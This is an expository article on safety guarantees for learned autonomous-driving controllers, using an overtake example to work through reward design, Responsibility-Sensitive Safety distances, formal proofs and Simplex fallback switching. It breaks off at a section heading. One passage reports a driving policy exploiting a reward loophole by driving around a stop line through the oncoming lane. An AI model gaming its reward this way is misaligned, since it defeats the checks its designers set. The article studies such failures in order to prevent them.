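# Safety guarantees for learned controllers in autonomous vehicle manoeuvres

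## Learned controllers, overtaking and what a safety guarantee states

A learned controller is a driving policy or planner, usually a neural network, that engineers train rather than program by hand. It can control an autonomous vehicle during a lane change, a merge or an overtake. Training raises the controller's average score or brings its behaviour closer to recorded human driving. Neither limits what the controller will command in situations that were not in its training.

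A safety guarantee is a claim that a stated harm will not occur, or will occur at most at a stated rate, if listed assumptions hold. Some guarantees concern the network itself, and others concern a safety layer, which is any component between the learned controller and the actuators (steering, motor and brakes) that can block, replace or change the controller's output. The field borrows from control theory, formal software verification and vehicle testing, and its methods differ considerably in what they prove and how much they assume.

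Overtaking on a two-way road is demanding because the ego vehicle (the automated vehicle whose behaviour the guarantee is meant to bound) must spend several seconds in the oncoming lane, and the vehicle ahead blocks part of its view. Wang, Jiang and Chen (2025), in *MDP-Based High-Level Decision-Making for Combining Safety and Optimality*, count it among the most hazardous manoeuvres for human drivers. Commercial systems already overtake by themselves on multi-lane freeways, but Bauske and Fleig (2025), in *You Shall Not Pass*, knew of no commercial assistant for overtaking on rural roads with opposing traffic.

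### The driving chain

Engineers have traditionally divided driving into four steps. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of nearby objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a manoeuvre and then a trajectory, which is a path with a speed for every point on it. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, see an advantage in this division, since each module has a clear objective and fails in ways that engineers can interpret. They also see a weakness in how the modules connect, because a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use.

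Planning often has layers of its own. In the overtaking controller of Wang and colleagues, the upper layer decides once a second whether to follow the lane, wait or overtake, and a path planner beneath it updates the trajectory every quarter of a second. A proof about one layer typically relies on the output of the other layers being correct. A theorem about the decision to overtake therefore does not cover cases where perception has missed an oncoming car.

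### Three kinds of learned controller

A reinforcement-learning policy learns by trial and error, mostly in simulation. At each step it receives a description of the traffic, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over a drive. The network in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) takes in 29 numbers, which give the position, speed and heading of the ego vehicle and four neighbours, plus a few facts about lanes and the desired speed. It outputs one of five commands (faster, hold speed, slower, change left, change right). The policy in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) takes in up to 63 objects and 200 pieces of road line within 100 m, and outputs an acceleration and a steering angle ten times a second. In both studies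 the simulator supplies the true positions and speeds, so perception error does not affect the results.

An imitation policy learns from recorded driving. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a network to reproduce what an expert did in each recorded situation. One well-known design, which *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) summarises, takes in a camera image, vehicle measurements and a high-level command such as "turn left", and outputs a driving action. It needs the command because the same junction calls for different steering depending on the route. The known flaw of cloning is that a small error takes the network into situations that the expert's log rarely contains, where its errors grow. Guan and colleagues trace both off-route driving and collisions to this drift. The problem is plausibly worse than average for overtaking, because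 few recorded drives will include an overtake that the driver had to abandon halfway.

An end-to-end planner replaces several stages of the driving pipeline with one jointly trained system. It takes in sensor data, often from several cameras and sometimes lidar, along with the vehicle's own motion and the route. Today it usually outputs a trajectory or a sequence of waypoints, which a conventional controller then follows. Many end-to-end planners still compute an intermediate map of lanes and objects, but they learn that map to improve the final plan.

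These categories overlap because "end-to-end" refers to a network's inputs and outputs, while the other two names refer to how it learns. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, sorts one family of end-to-end models by whether they learn from demonstrations or by exploration. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines all three approaches. A teacher first learns by reinforcement from object-level data, and a camera-based student then learns to imitate it in situations that arise in simulated traffic.

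For safety, the form of the output matters more than the training method. A safety layer can check a trajectory for conflicts with the road edge and other vehicles before the car follows it. A steering angle alone is harder to check because its effect depends on the vehicle's state and the network's next commands. The public evidence for both kinds of learned planner is empirical. Guan and colleagues tabulate twenty representative methods, for which the evidence consists of road demonstrations, simulated routes, benchmark scores and internal tests, and they list run-time safety assurance as an open challenge.

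### The overtake in numbers

The methods can be compared using one overtake with fixed numbers. The ego vehicle is 5 m long and drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h) behind a 15 m long truck driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The ego vehicle pulls out when it is 20 m behind the truck and returns to its lane when its rear is 20 m ahead of the truck's front. An oncoming car drives at 25 m/s. All three vehicles hold their speed.

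The distance that the ego vehicle must gain on the truck is the sum that Bauske and Fleig use, two gaps and two vehicle lengths:

20 m + 15 m + 20 m + 5 m = 60 m

At a speed difference of 5 m/s, the ego vehicle takes 12 s to gain the required 60 m on the truck. The truck covers 240 m in that time, so the ego vehicle covers 300 m. The oncoming car covers another 300 m. The manoeuvre therefore needs about 600 m of clear road, which leaves no margin because the two cars would meet just as the ego vehicle completes its return. This calculation ignores the sideways movement, which adds less than a ten-thousandth to the distance.

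Bauske and Fleig put the range of the usual radar and lidar units at up to 200 m and that of cameras at up to 250 m, and cite a need of up to 900 m for overtaking. Sensors on vehicles built for driverless service have longer ranges. Waymo reports a lidar range of up to 300 m in *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads*. For its sixth-generation system, Waymo (2024) claims overlapping fields of view up to 500 m, by day and night and in a range of weather. The oncoming car and the ego vehicle approach each other at 50 m/s, so dividing each range by that speed gives the warning time.

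| What limits the view | Range | Time until the cars meet | Short of 600 m by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input of the policy of Sisask and colleagues | 100 m | 2 s | 500 m |
| Usual radar and lidar | 200 m | 4 s | 400 m |
| Usual cameras | 250 m | 5 s | 350 m |
| Waymo lidar | 300 m | 6 s | 300 m |
| Waymo sixth-generation suite | 500 m | 10 s | 100 m |

The policy in the top row learned to drive in a city, so its short range reflects slower traffic. The 500 m in the bottom row also needs some caution, because a field of view that long does not by itself show that the system can measure a small car's speed at that distance. Waymo (2026) says its imaging radar tracks distance, velocity and size in all lighting and weather conditions, but no sensor on the car can see through the truck ahead.

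On these figures, no listed system can see far enough when pulling out to confirm that the whole overtake is clear. The ego vehicle may still be able to overtake, because it can abandon the manoeuvre partway through. Bauske and Fleig place the point of no return where the centres of the two vehicles align, and ask how much clear road the driver needs from there. In the running example, the centres start 30 m apart and align after 6 s. The remaining 6 s require 300 m of clear road. A 500 m view covers that, a 300 m lidar just reaches it, and a 250 m camera does not. But until the point of no return, the ego vehicle must always have a safe way back behind the truck, and braking and dropping back also take time and road. Some designs give this job to a simpler fallback controller with its own proof of safety.

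### What a guarantee states

A usable guarantee has four parts: the harm it excludes, the period it covers, the assumptions it rests on and its strength.

A safety guarantee needs a definition of harm that someone could check. For the overtake, the condition could be "the ego vehicle touches no other vehicle". "The ego vehicle never causes a collision" is weaker, because it permits crashes that are another driver's fault. Neither condition rules out leaving the road. The guarantee may cover the 12 s of the manoeuvre, a whole trip or all future time, and the probability of failure depends on which period is chosen. For example, if a controller completes each overtake safely with probability 0.999 and the overtakes are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand overtakes is about 63 per cent.

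Assumptions connect the mathematics to the vehicle. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, make the connection precise by separating two kinds of claim. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model of the system, together with the data and networks that went into the design. An operational guarantee is a property of the real vehicle in its real surroundings. An assumption is a statement, open to test, about how the model and the vehicle match, and the inference runs:

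abstract guarantee + assumptions that hold → operational guarantee

When an assumption fails, the theorem stays true of the model and no longer supports any conclusion about the car.

The overtaking controller of Wang and colleagues illustrates all four parts, although it uses optimisation and hand-written rules rather than a trained network. The harm is entry into an ellipse around any other vehicle. The period is unlimited because, under the theorem, if the optimisation has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step. The strength is absolute within the model. The assumptions include a finite number of vehicles in the other lane, distance and time thresholds above certain minimum values, a known size and position for each vehicle, and a lower-level controller that follows the planned path perfectly. No real car meets the last condition exactly. The constraint also applies only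 at discrete steps, which are one second apart in the upper layer of the simulated system. The two cars in the running example get 50 m closer between one such step and the next, and the path planner is responsible for the motion in between.

Many assumptions concern the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which a driving system is designed. In the running example, the domain might be a straight, dry rural road in daylight, with traffic at no more than 25 m/s. If the oncoming driver is travelling at 35 m/s, the same overtake needs 12 × (25 + 35) = 720 m, and the guarantee no longer holds for a controller that checked for only 600 m. Wang and colleagues advise a larger safe distance in rain or snow, so a setting for dry roads does not apply on wet ones.

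Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance published between 2014 and 2024. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often applied only to particular starting conditions. Learned driving most needs precise assumptions about sensing, perception and neural networks, yet assumptions about sensing and perception were often vague, and those about neural networks were rarely explicit.

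The remaining part of a safety guarantee is its strength. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) distinguishes three levels of constraint. A hard constraint holds at all times. A probabilistic constraint holds with at least a stated probability p, and becomes hard when p = 1. A soft constraint is only a term in the objective that encourages the system to respect it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that in convex problems, a large enough penalty can recover the hard-constrained solution whenever one exists, so that violations occur only when they are unavoidable. Driving around other vehicles is seldom a convex problem, so this result is of limited use here.

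A popular intermediate form in reinforcement learning limits the expected cost of violations. Training then seeks the highest expected reward subject to

E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ C

where cₜ is the cost of a violation at step t, γ is a discount factor of at most 1 and C is the budget. The bound applies to an average. If a collision costs 1 and ends the drive, then with γ = 1 a budget of 0.01 per overtake is compatible with one crash in every hundred overtakes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, report that such methods often fail to reach zero violations, mainly because the learning signal thins out as violations become rare.

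Where no bound exists, the remaining evidence is a count of failures in tests. Sisask and colleagues quote a result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents for Gigaflow, a system whose policy learned by driving among copies of itself. That result comes from one simulator in which every other driver runs the same policy, and cooperation among the copies may account for part of it. Sisask and colleagues also trained similar but smaller policies and put them among differently programmed vehicles. In one recurring failure, the policy pulled out to overtake while another vehicle approached, both braked, and neither gave way afterwards.

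### Why a high reward is not a guarantee

The reward in reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for crashing, but a high score does not establish that a controller is safe. Hu and colleagues point out that training maximises an expected total and cannot directly enforce a hard constraint such as collision avoidance. Because rewards and penalties are added together, a gain in speed can offset a higher risk of collision, and the size of the penalty determines how much risk it can offset.

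Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculated how published reward functions trade crashes against completed trips. They compared three outcomes: a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash higher than the parked car. The team then calculated how often a policy could crash before staying parked became the better choice. With an invented reward of +100 for arrival, −100 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, any policy that arrives on more than half of its trips scores better than not driving. The penalty would have to be about 100 million for staying parked to beat any policy that crashes more than once in a million trips. By the team's rough estimate, a policy could crash as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in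 the United States and still score at least as well as a parked car under all nine published functions. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety standards don't apply. These are older reward functions, and designers have a reason for leniency, since a very large penalty early in training can teach a policy never to move. Even so, the mere presence of a collision penalty is weak evidence that a reward function favours safe driving.

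A reward can also leave a loophole. Sisask and colleagues penalised their policy for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane that enters the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the policy avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane.

The clearest evidence on overtaking comes from *Fading Expert Guidance* by Lu, Alcan and Kyrki (2023, revised 2026). They simulated a 1,000 m road with one lane in each direction. The learned controller received the positions, speeds and headings of nearby vehicles and set acceleration and steering. Its reward combined speed, comfort, low energy use, a penalty for collisions and a bonus for arrival. They trained it with three standard algorithms: PPO, which learns only from recent driving, and TD3 and SAC, which also reuse stored experience.

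Each algorithm ran with and without a model-based expert. The expert computes an optimal trajectory whenever a feasible one exists. When none does, it follows the vehicle ahead or, if already in the oncoming lane, merges back: behind the other vehicle if the ego vehicle's centre is still behind that vehicle's centre, and in front of it otherwise. During training the network minimises

policy loss + β(t) × (distance from the expert's action)

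where the weight β(t) shrinks exponentially to about 2 per cent of its initial value. Early on, the network stays close to the expert. Later the reward dominates, and at deployment the expert is gone. Lu and colleagues evaluated every method over 50 episodes, ten for each of five training runs.

| Method | Mean episode reward | Vehicle collision rate | Boundary collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 5,941 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
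| PPO | 5,437 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO with guidance | 6,422 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| TD3 | 3,462 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| TD3 with guidance | 6,703 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| SAC | 10,113 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| SAC with guidance | 14,880 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Guidance raised the reward for all three algorithms but reduced collisions with other vehicles only with SAC, where the collision rate fell from 0.7 to 0.3. With TD3, the rate rose from 0.2 to 0.8 while the reward nearly doubled. With PPO, the reward rose by 18 per cent, but every episode ended in a collision with another vehicle, with or without guidance.

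The TD3 result also shows why a guarantee has to specify which harm it covers. Guidance changed the main type of crash from running off the road to hitting other vehicles. Since an episode ends at the first collision, the rates of these two crash types add up to the share of episodes that ended in a crash, which fell from 100 to 80 per cent with guidance. Whether TD3 became safer depends on which crashes one counts and how one weighs them. Even the best controller in the table crashed in half of its episodes.

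These rates come from a stress test. The ego vehicle started at 45 m/s (162 km/h) and could reach 60 m/s (216 km/h), with oncoming vehicles about 180 m apart. Lu and colleagues chose the speeds so that the controller would often have to abandon an overtake, and they warn against reading the rates as forecasts for real roads. The sample is also small. There were no boundary collisions in 50 episodes, but their approximate 95 per cent interval includes true rates of up to 7 per cent. The changes in vehicle collisions for SAC and TD3 are too large to be explained by the number of episodes alone, but each method had only five training runs, and another set of runs could shift them.

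The expert provides no assurance of safety either. It hit another vehicle in every episode, despite having explicit constraints, a monitor for infeasible plans and a fallback for each case. Lu and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a safety certificate. They write that fading guidance as a whole "does not provide a formal or uniform safety guarantee", and they leave formal safety mechanisms to future work, as additional safeguards for the deployed controller.

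## Safe-distance rules and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A safety layer needs a test for whether a command is acceptable, and the simplest is a minimum distance to other vehicles. If the ego vehicle always keeps enough room to stop behind the vehicle ahead, it will not run into it, however its controller was trained. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, sets out the best-known distances of this kind. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a set of safe distances and prescribed responses meant to ensure that the ego vehicle never causes a collision.

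RSS does not guarantee that the ego vehicle will never be in a collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it, and the only way to rule out such positions is not to drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore base RSS on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. They express this duty as five rules, and the rest of the model specifies numerically what counts as reasonable. The rules are not to hit a car from behind, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on right of way, to take care where the view is limited, and to avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

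### The distance behind the truck

When two vehicles travel in the same direction, RSS makes the rear one responsible for the gap. The ego vehicle has to allow for a bad moment, in which the truck brakes as hard as it can just as the ego vehicle is accelerating. The ego vehicle needs a response time ρ to react, and may still be gaining speed at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder until it stops, where b is the rate it is sure to achieve. The truck brakes at no more than B. If v is the ego vehicle's speed and u the truck's, the smallest safe gap is

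d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative.

For the running example, let ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time the ego vehicle covers vρ = 12.5 m at its current speed, plus ½aρ² = 0.25 m from accelerating. It is then travelling at 26 m/s and needs (v + aρ)²/(2b) = 84.5 m to stop. The truck's braking distance, u²/(2B) = 25 m, is subtracted because the truck moves forward while it stops. The safe gap is therefore about 72 m, more than three times the 20 m at which the ego vehicle pulls out in the original example.

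### The distance to an oncoming car

Two vehicles driving towards each other both use up the gap, so both have to brake and nothing is subtracted. If w is the oncoming car's speed and c the braking it is sure to achieve, the safe distance is

d = [vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b)] + [wρ + ½aρ² + (w + aρ)²/(2c)]

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect harder braking from the vehicle on the wrong side of the road, which is the ego vehicle during an overtake. The braking rate c expected of the oncoming car can therefore be smaller than the ego vehicle's rate b. If both cars brake at 4 m/s², each needs about 97 m to respond and stop, so the safe distance is about 195 m. At a closing speed of 50 m/s, the cars would cover that distance in less than 4 s.

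### An overtake that keeps these distances

The ego vehicle also needs a safe gap when it returns to its lane, because the truck is then behind it. With the same four limits applied to the truck, that gap is about 26 m. It is shorter than the gap before the pass because the faster vehicle is now in front.

The ego vehicle must now gain 72 + 26 m of gaps and 20 m of vehicle lengths on the truck, or about 119 m. At 5 m/s this takes nearly 24 s, during which the ego vehicle and the oncoming car together cover about 1.2 km. Keeping RSS gaps before and after the pass therefore doubles the 600 m of clear road needed in the original example.

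Even with this distance, the two cars would meet just as the ego vehicle returns to its lane. To keep the head-on distance as well, the ego vehicle needs another 195 m, for a total of nearly 1.4 km. It could shorten this by first slowing to the truck's 20 m/s, which cuts the gap behind the truck to 40 m, and then accelerating at 2 m/s² in the oncoming lane. That lowers the 1.2 km to about 920 m, before adding the head-on distance.

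The ego vehicle also needs more clear road at the point of no return. From there it takes another 7.3 s to open the 26 m gap, and the two cars together cover 363 m in that time. Adding the head-on distance brings the clear road needed to about 560 m, which exceeds the longest sensor range in the earlier comparison, 500 m. Under RSS, the ego vehicle must allow for a vehicle in any hidden position, at any speed that the model does not class as unreasonable.

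### Dangerous situations and proper responses

The safe lateral distance follows the same pattern. Both vehicles may accelerate towards each other during the response time, and each then brakes its sideways motion to zero. A small buffer must still remain between them because no car holds its lateral position perfectly. With illustrative limits of 0.2 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for sideways braking, an ego vehicle drifting towards the truck at 1 m/s needs about 1.3 m plus the buffer. If neither vehicle is drifting, 6 cm plus the buffer is enough.

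A situation is dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short. This is why the ego vehicle may drive beside the truck at all. The proper response depends on which distance became too short last:

- If the ego vehicle closes in on the truck in its own lane, the longitudinal distance fails last. The ego vehicle must brake at b or harder once the response time is over, and continue until the gap is safe.
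- If the ego vehicle starts to return when it is only 10 m ahead of the truck, the lateral distance fails last. It must stop moving sideways.
- If the ego vehicle meets an oncoming car in the same lane, both must brake to a standstill. This limits speed and not steering, so the ego vehicle may still return to its own lane if there is a safe gap.

When the other driver does not respond properly, the ego vehicle has an extra duty to swerve or brake harder if this avoids the crash and does not break its obligations to anyone else. To check this, it assumes that the other vehicle will keep its current acceleration.

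### Why proper responses prevent collisions

For one lane, the proof is by induction over time. Suppose the gap to the truck is safe. A collision requires a gap of zero, so the gap must become unsafe first. At that moment, the ego vehicle still has the full safe distance, which is enough to react, brake and stop behind the truck even in the worst case. The proper response therefore ends either with the gap safe again or with the ego vehicle at a standstill, where it must wait until the gap is safe. The same argument then applies again, for as long as the vehicles drive. The result holds if the truck never brakes harder than B and never rolls backwards.

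Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes by applying it to every pair of vehicles. Each neighbour limits the ego vehicle's acceleration, and meeting the strictest limit satisfies all the others. The ego vehicle can therefore check its neighbours one at a time, without checking every combination of their movements.

The guarantee of no collisions across several lanes, however, makes the stronger assumption that *every* car responds properly. For a single well-behaved car among others, the guarantee follows from how RSS defines responsibility. A driver is responsible for a crash if that driver did not respond properly, so a car that always does so is never responsible. The claim that it "never causes a collision" is proved for following another vehicle, but in oncoming traffic it depends partly on how RSS assigns blame.

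Hidden objects complicate how RSS assigns blame. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle. The follower may be unable to stop in time. Under RSS, the follower is not to blame, because it was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own safe distance. The car that swerved was not in the crash, so it is unclear whether it can be blamed either. If every driver follows the rules, including those for limited visibility, the proof rules out this crash too.

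### How much the parameters decide

The formula contains four numbers that someone has to choose, and the gap behind the truck depends heavily on them. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions made by a large language model, uses a simpler version for the German safe-distance rule. It leaves out acceleration during the response time:

d = vρ + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, sets the reaction time to 0.32 s and the braking of both vehicles to 11.5 m/s². These values give a safe distance of about 18 m in the running example.

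| Setting | Response time | Ego braking (b) | Hardest truck braking (B) | Gap behind truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS, running example | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 72 m |
| RSS, faster response | 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 65 m |
| RSS, stronger ego brakes | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| RSS, ego vehicle on a slippery surface | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 157 m |
| RSS, no limit on truck braking | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | unlimited | 97 m |
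| Simpler formula, lane-change settings | 0.32 s | 11.5 m/s² | 11.5 m/s² | 18 m |

The formulas hardly differ, and most of the difference between 72 m and 18 m comes from the assumed braking of the ego vehicle, b. Raising b alone from 4 to 8 m/s² reduces the required gap to 30 m.

A deceleration of 11.5 m/s² is about 1.2 g, but *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) puts the design limit of most vehicles at 1 g or less. The figure is therefore cautious for the truck and optimistic for the ego vehicle, and these effects largely cancel out as long as both brake equally well. If the ego vehicle keeps the 18 m gap but can brake at only 4 m/s² while the truck brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the truck less than 2 s after the truck starts to brake, at a relative speed of about 13.5 m/s (49 km/h).

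Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger B covers more real braking manoeuvres but makes driving more defensive. With no limit on B, the ego vehicle has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the values, with separate ones for robotic and human drivers and for wet, snowy or icy roads. This would settle what a vehicle may legally assume, but a particular truck might still not behave as assumed.

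### Formal treatments of the rules

The original proofs are short arguments on paper. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) gives them a more exact logical structure, in which each rule pairs a condition with a response. The condition must depend only on current quantities, such as positions and speeds, so the vehicle can check it immediately. The response is a control strategy, usually one that brings the vehicle to a stop.

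Each rule needs two proofs. The safety proof shows that no collision follows if the response begins while the condition holds, and it may assume that other road users behave responsibly. The responsibility proof shows that the ego vehicle also behaves responsibly, so that others can make the same assumption about it. Hasuo uses the safety proofs to derive a general theorem that a drive contains no collision if, at every moment, some rule's condition holds or the vehicle is carrying out a response it began in time.

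Hasuo's proofs are also pen-and-paper proofs, and the responsibility proof is informal because the five principles have no exact definition. According to Hasuo, the theorem is hard to apply to a whole vehicle because it is hard to prove that a controller with learned components obeys the rules, and because each driving scenario needs its own rule. Part of the solution may be to use the condition to decide when a simpler fallback controller takes over.

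*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) verifies the longitudinal rules for two cars in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. In the model, the cars may choose any acceleration within their limits while the gap is safe, and must otherwise follow the proper response. A single proof therefore covers every controller that stays within these bounds, including a learned one. The key property in the same-direction proof is that, at every step, the point where the rear car would stop if it braked at b is never beyond the point where the front car would stop if it braked at B.

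Strauss and Mitsch proved that RSS distances prevent collisions in both the same-direction and oncoming cases. They also proved that these distances are minimal for the given parameters, since any shorter starting gap allows a collision in the worst case. Guaranteeing safety with a shorter gap requires changing the parameters or the permitted responses.

They then narrowed the model to controllers that make only one choice at each step, and translated these into Python with a proof that the translation preserves safety. The proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers. For code without such a proof, the team generated monitors from the model, which raise an alarm when a simulated car's behaviour departs from the model. In one test, a faulty controller accelerated for one step too long, and the monitor raised the alarm early enough that the proper response would still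 have prevented the crash.

This work does not prove the lateral rules. A car has to stop before it can reverse, which keeps the longitudinal cases separate, but it can change direction sideways without stopping. The machine-checked part therefore covers following the truck and facing the oncoming car, but not the lane changes between them. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) has a similar gap, since its proof for a car with a neural controller covers only a single lane, where the order of the vehicles never changes.

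A car can also avoid a crash without completing its manoeuvre. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes goal-aware RSS, an extension for proving both collision avoidance and completion. Its test case is a car that must cross lanes and stop at a given place on the shoulder. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses the same case and explains the method. The designer splits the manoeuvre into stages and works backwards from the goal, deriving the condition under which each stage can succeed. For an overtake, the same procedure would start from the safe return and end with a condition for pulling out, much like the 1.4 km above.

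### Objections and replies

Koopman and colleagues examined RSS in a joint project with Intel, which was using it in a test fleet with Mobileye. They found that the same-direction formula can miss a collision because it compares only where the two vehicles stop. A rear car with better brakes can hit the front vehicle while both are still moving, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the front vehicle's.

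The original formula can give too short a gap when the ego vehicle can brake harder than the vehicle ahead, such as a truck. Suppose that the truck can brake at no more than 4 m/s² and the ego vehicle is sure of 8 m/s². The formula then gives a safe gap of 5 m, but the ego vehicle closes in by 3.25 m during the response time and by another 8 m before the two speeds match, so it needs more than 11 m. Koopman and colleagues add a term for such cases. The original proof still holds because it assumes that the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking, b, is smaller than the lead vehicle's maximum braking, B. Hasuo makes the same assumption, as do Strauss and Mitsch, so their results do not cover this case either.

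Their broader objection is that nobody knows the parameters exactly. The truck may have better tyres or brakes than expected. The ego vehicle's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn, and a bend leaves less tyre grip for braking. Two vehicles on the same road can also have different grip, for instance if the one in front brakes on a cleared track while the one behind is slightly to the side, on ice.

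Koopman and colleagues calculated the following gaps needed for two vehicles at 25 m/s with a response time of 0.5 s. If the lead vehicle can brake at up to 1 g, the ego vehicle needs about 40 m when it can brake at 0.6 g or more. It needs 100 m if it can be sure of only 0.3 g, and 695 m on ice at 0.05 g. A vehicle that always assumed 0.05 g would be unusable on a dry road.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, such as flat dry road or icy hills, each with its own bounds on friction and braking. RSS can then be proved within each part. The remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has identified the right part, which they suggest judging from weather, maps and prior probabilities. This approach makes dry-road driving practical, but the overall guarantee becomes probabilistic, and they leave the mathematics of transitions between parts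 to future work.

RSS may not prevent a collision when another driver breaks the rules. Suppose the ego vehicle meets the oncoming car at exactly the safe distance of 195 m and responds properly, but the other driver is distracted and keeps driving at 25 m/s. If the ego vehicle has no gap to return to, the cars collide at a closing speed of about 35 m/s (127 km/h). Under RSS, the other driver is to blame. Hasuo sees a practical benefit in this, because a clear boundary of responsibility limits the manufacturer's liability, but it does not protect the passengers.

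George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, object that RSS assigns blame without explicitly considering causation, which matters in law. Under RSS, a driver who brakes too gently is responsible even if full braking would have changed nothing. They propose measuring how much one road user's action reduces the collision-free actions open to another, compared with the action others would expect by convention. RSS could supply that expected action, so the measure can complement the rules.

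The remaining complaint is that the distances are too long for real traffic. In steady following, this depends on the parameters. With the values of the running example, the required distance behind the truck at 20 m/s is 40 m, which matches the common two-second rule. The required distance grows when the ego vehicle approaches faster than the truck is moving, as it does before an overtake. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical test scenarios, adds that RSS can overestimate the distance needed in near misses, because it assumes both a full response time and weak braking.

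Mobileye replies that usefulness was a design goal from the start. *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that overly defensive cars would block traffic, and it uses a different braking profile to adapt RSS for assisting human drivers while keeping the formal guarantees. Hasuo mentions another remedy, letting the rear vehicle swerve as well as brake. This permits shorter gaps, but on a two-way road it helps only if there is room to swerve.

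### Recent work on the parameters

Some recent work builds safe distances into learned components. *SafeCast* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) feeds these distances to a network that forecasts other vehicles' motion. It keeps the distance parameters fixed, partly to simplify learning, and suggests that later versions could adjust them during the drive. The paper describes its forecasts as inherently compliant with safety rules, but a network that receives a safe distance as an input can still produce a forecast that violates it.

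*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) lets the response time vary. The vehicle can send trajectory planning to an external server, which reduces the computing needed on board but adds a wireless delay. While the server is in use, the gap is checked against the safe distance for the longer response time. If the gap is shorter than that distance but still long enough for the vehicle to switch back to its own planner, the situation is "guarded" and the vehicle prepares to switch.

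In the running example, suppose the response time is 0.5 s on board and 1 s through the server, and switching takes 0.1 s. Behind the truck, the ego vehicle could then use the server freely beyond 92 m. Between 76 and 92 m it would prepare to switch, and below 76 m it would plan on board and begin the proper response. Dehler and colleagues report that their method was safer than earlier offloading methods in simulation and in tests with a real vehicle, but spent less time on the server. The distances hold only if the delay stays below the value in the formula, and the delay of a wireless connection can exceed that value without warning.

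## Switching from the learned controller to a fallback controller

A safe-distance rule determines when the ego vehicle must respond, but a learned controller may violate the rule. The simplex architecture adds a simpler fallback controller that responds instead. The learned controller drives most of the time. The fallback controller may be slower or less comfortable, but engineers have proved it safe in a certain set of states. A decision module monitors the vehicle and determines which controller's commands reach the actuators.

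According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the Simplex architecture was originally intended for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while a system was running. Learned controllers pose a similar problem because they may perform well even though nobody can prove them safe.

The safety proof treats the learned controller as a black box. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that it stays valid when that controller changes. A manufacturer could retrain its network every week without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that some confidence in the main controller is still needed.

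In one example from practice, the main controller was a human. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 fighter over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to crash, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet (about 900 m) above the ground.

### The condition for switching

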